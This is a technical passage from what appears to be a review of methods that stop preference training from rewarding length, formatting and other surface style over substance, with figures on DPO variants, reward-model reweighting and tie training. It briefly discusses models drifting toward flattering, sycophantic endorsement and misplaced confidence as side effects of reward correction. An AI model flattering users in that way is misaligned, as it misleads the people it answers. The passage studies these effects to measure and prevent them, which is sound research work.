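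The results were clearer on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after the style-debiased version. The ordering was the same for two other base models, although each AToKE result comes from one seed.

The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and only if the style difference is the same in both groups. The method also needs a judge to assess every pair (387,287 for AToKE) and a further penalty to keep the correct rejected answers from becoming less likely. With too much training, the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

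For subtle values, reversing labels is riskier than randomizing them. If the chosen answer differed from the rejected one only in admitting uncertainty, a judge that checks only facts would class the pair as style-only, and reversing its label would train the model against admitting uncertainty.

### Length penalties

The older corrections deal with length alone. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* brought RLHF's length penalty to DPO in 2024. If the penalty is α per token, solving for the margin as in the original derivation gives the loss

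−log σ(m + α(|y_c| − |y_r|)),

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer starts with a credit of 1, which lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.27. A chosen answer that is 100 tokens shorter starts at −1, with a weight of 0.73. Pairs won by the shorter answer therefore count almost three times as much at first.

Other methods, such as SimPO, change how the loss measures reward. SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens drawn from the two answers. These corrections take little compute and are still used, often as baselines for newer methods. On the article questions, Yamamoto and Kawahara found that SamPO reached 57.3%, better than ordinary DPO but below their own method. The SamPO model's answers shrank to just "Answer: X", whereas the style-debiased model recalled the relevant facts first and wrote about 200 words.

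### Training with rating gaps

An ordinary label records only which answer won. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also use the gap g between the two answers' ratings. Their first method, RDPO, changes the loss to −log σ(m − cg), where m is the model's margin between the two answers and c reflects how much the developer trusts the ratings. Pairs with a larger rating gap therefore need a larger margin to reach the same loss.

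This rule works against subtle preferences because it gives pairs with smaller gaps less weight at the start. With c at 1, a pair with a gap of 2 starts with a weight of 0.88, while a pair with a gap of 0.25, which is how much one point of honesty changes UltraFeedback's average, starts with a weight of 0.56.

The second method, ML-RDPO, looks more promising in principle. It adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls the margin towards the rating gap:

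(g − m)² / (2V),

where a smaller V means more trust in the ratings. This term pushes back if a conspicuous feature has carried the margin past g. With accurate ratings, fullness should then get only as much weight as the judge gave it, although a pair with a gap of 0.25 would settle at a margin near 0.25, or 56% confidence.

Viano and colleagues prove that the amount of data ML-RDPO needs grows only polynomially with the range of the true reward, whereas the known guarantees for methods without ratings require an amount that grows exponentially. In tests with three models and two benchmarks of general requests, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons and came second or third in the others. Swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs hardly affected RDPO when it relied moderately on the ratings, but its performance fell quickly when it relied on them heavily. ML-RDPO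 still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

The method requires collecting ratings, though UltraFeedback already includes them. The experiments measured overall win rates, so they do not show whether honesty or any other single quality improved.

### Reweighting groups and individual pairs

Group-robust training, developed for classifiers, minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. In the two-feature example, the groups would be the typical pairs and the exceptions. If both groups counted equally, the differences in the conspicuous feature would cancel, that feature's weight would stay at zero, and the model would rank every pair by the subtle feature from the first step. This requires knowing which pairs are exceptions. If many of the exceptions are mislabelled, the method gives extra weight to the errors. A group whose raters contradict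 each other may also keep the highest loss no matter how long training lasts.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) trains reward models without group labels. It uses simple rules to rewrite each chosen answer, changing features such as formatting, verbosity and tone but not the main content. During training, it measures how much the rewriting changes the reward margin and whether the rejected answer then scores higher. The more sensitive a pair is to the rewriting, the less weight it gets, down to a minimum of 0.1.

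Computing the sensitivities only before training gave worse results than not reweighting at all, because an untrained reward model has not yet developed the tendencies the method is designed to measure. Repeating the measurements during training requires extra forward passes. The rules also have to distinguish surface features from substance. For example, a rule that neutralized tone by removing hedges would lower the weight of pairs meant to teach honest uncertainty.

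In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) start from the behaviour they want to change. They train a reward model, sample many slightly different versions of its weights, and measure how each training pair's loss varies with the loss on parts of a benchmark. They use these relationships, called susceptibilities, to predict how giving a pair more weight would affect each part. They then invert the susceptibilities to get a weight for each pair in a second training run, and swap a pair's labels if its weight is negative.

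Both groups used RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer's style is more elaborate than the incorrect answer's in the Easy part, the same in the Normal part, and plainer in the Hard part.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
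| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Susceptibilities, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Susceptibilities, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

The Normal column is the most relevant to subtle preferences, because style cannot help there. DynaCF gained almost four points on it, which suggests that the model got better at judging substance. Reweighting by susceptibilities made Gemma less dependent on style but hardly changed its accuracy when the styles matched. The two studies used different training data, so we can't tell from the table which method is better.

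Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, before the second training run. The resulting weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, where the three-target version raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points. On a Llama model, the weights added only 2.8 points. RM-Bench was used both to set the targets and to measure the gains, which favours the method. On RewardBench 2, a separate test, Gemma's accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen.

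### Whether suppressing one bias strengthens another

The main objection to these methods is that spurious features tend to correlate with one another, so a model that is no longer rewarded for one may learn another instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives this problem its name. In its central experiment, the length penalty described earlier left the model more confident but less accurate on open-ended questions, and made its confidence a poorer guide to correctness. These results are averages over four random seeds per setting.

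Length may also be related to flattery. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing personal conflicts, those that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for model and prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the length-penalty experiment.

The researchers also retested a published length calibration on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias for or against length. On one model, using the calibrated reward to pick the best of several mathematics answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

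A theorem in the same paper shows why ordinary tests can miss this. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and identical scores on a fixed set of answers, but different reference models. After training, one case is a clean success, one has a side effect that the benefit outweighs, one replaces the old bias with another, and one overcorrects. No score computed on the fixed answers can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward. None of the 30 published mitigation works in the survey reported the evidence needed to establish a clean success.

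Tie training can have the same problem if the ties vary only one feature. Suppose length and formatting predict the label equally well, and their differences have a correlation of 0.5. The table uses Moya and colleagues' linear approximation with one tie per ordinary pair, and gives the weights in relative units.

| Ties added | Weight on length | Weight on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
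| Ties that differ in length | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Ties that differ in both, independently | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Training on ties that vary only in length makes the model rely more on formatting. Moya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ties reduce the combined size of the spurious weights, but one of those weights can still grow. The natural solution is to vary several features at once, as their cross-prompt ties would.

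The other methods also partly address this problem. Yamamoto and Kawahara try to cancel style as a whole instead of one feature, and their preference training lowered average scores on six general benchmarks by only about one point. *DynaCF* tests several kinds of surface change, and Wang and colleagues can set a separate target for each kind of task. But none of their main experiments measures confidence or flattery in a trained model's answers, where the length penalty caused problems.

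### When the answers are not really equal

Tie training depends on correctly judging that the two answers are equally good. If they differ in a quality the judge missed, random labels teach the model that this quality doesn't matter.

In the two-feature example, suppose every tie also contains a subtle difference of the usual size. The subtle feature then predicts only 75% of the labels instead of all of them. By the formula for label noise, the largest margin it could produce on its own is now log 3, or about 1.1, where before there was no limit. A judge is most likely to call such a pair a tie when the preference is hard to see. Treating UltraFeedback pairs with equal average scores as ties would be especially risky, because one response can be more helpful but less honest than the other and still have the same average.

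Small errors in matching the tied pairs matter less. Moya and colleagues' hotels were only nearly equal in quality, but the method still worked because the tied hotels differed far more in irrelevant details. Editing one answer to create a tie is probably safer than asking a judge to find two equal answers, provided the edit doesn't change the meaning. Deleting "probably", for example, shortens an answer but also changes its claim.

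### How to detect a neglected preference

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail completely on a rare preference. For example, if 100 of 1,000 held-out pairs express the preference, a model can get all 100 wrong and still score 90%.

| Held-out pairs | Number | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference absent | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
| Preference present | 100 | 50 | 50.0% |
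| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |

A model can score well overall without learning anything useful about a rare preference. If pairs expressing that preference make up a tenth of the held-out set, a fall in their accuracy from 60% to 50% lowers the total by only one point, about the size of its standard error. Labeling held-out pairs by the preference they express makes it possible to track each group separately. A hundred pairs per group are too few, because chance alone would produce scores from about 40% to 60%. With 400, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

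When Wang and colleagues used three targets, Gemma's overall RM-Bench accuracy fell by only half a point, but its accuracy on the Easy version of safety questions that deserve an answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. The method had given these pairs too little weight, and resetting their weights reduced the drop from 44 points to 13.

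Tracking loss as well as accuracy helps show why a model is failing to learn a preference. If the margins are all near zero, accuracy is around 50% and the average loss is 0.69, so the model has barely responded to the preference. If half the margins are 2 and half are −2, accuracy is again 50%, but the average loss is 1.13. In that case the model strongly favors one response in each pair, but based on some other feature.

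To find out which surface feature a model may be relying on, a developer can train a simple classifier to predict the preferred answer from surface features alone, such as length, headings and bullet points. In most open datasets, the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time, but several features together can predict the preferred answer much better, as Curci and colleagues found with formatting. The most informative pairs are those the classifier gets wrong. In the two-feature example at step 20, the classifier and the model would both score 90%, and the model would fail on every pair the classifier missed. An accurate classifier does not prove that the model uses the same features, and an inaccurate one may just lack the right feature.

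Counterfactual pairs provide a more direct test. The developer changes only one feature of an answer and measures how the reward changes. To test for honesty, the developer could add "I'm not certain, but" to answers to questions that the evidence settles and to questions that it leaves open. A model that has learned when doubt is warranted should reward the phrase only on the open questions, whereas a model that has learned to reward or penalize the phrase itself will do so on both. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length to a third copy of each answer would separate the effect of the hedge from that of the extra words.

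The average change in reward can be misleading because increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. *Selective Tie Learning* uses the average squared margin on a held-out set of ties, which is zero only if the model scores both responses equally in every tie. *DynaCF* also counts how often a surface edit changes which response wins.

All these tests use answers that someone else has chosen. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends also checking what a language model writes under the corrected reward, either by picking the highest-scoring of several samples or by running a short round of reinforcement learning. Developers should repeat this with at least two reference models from different families, and compare the answers' length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy before and after the correction.
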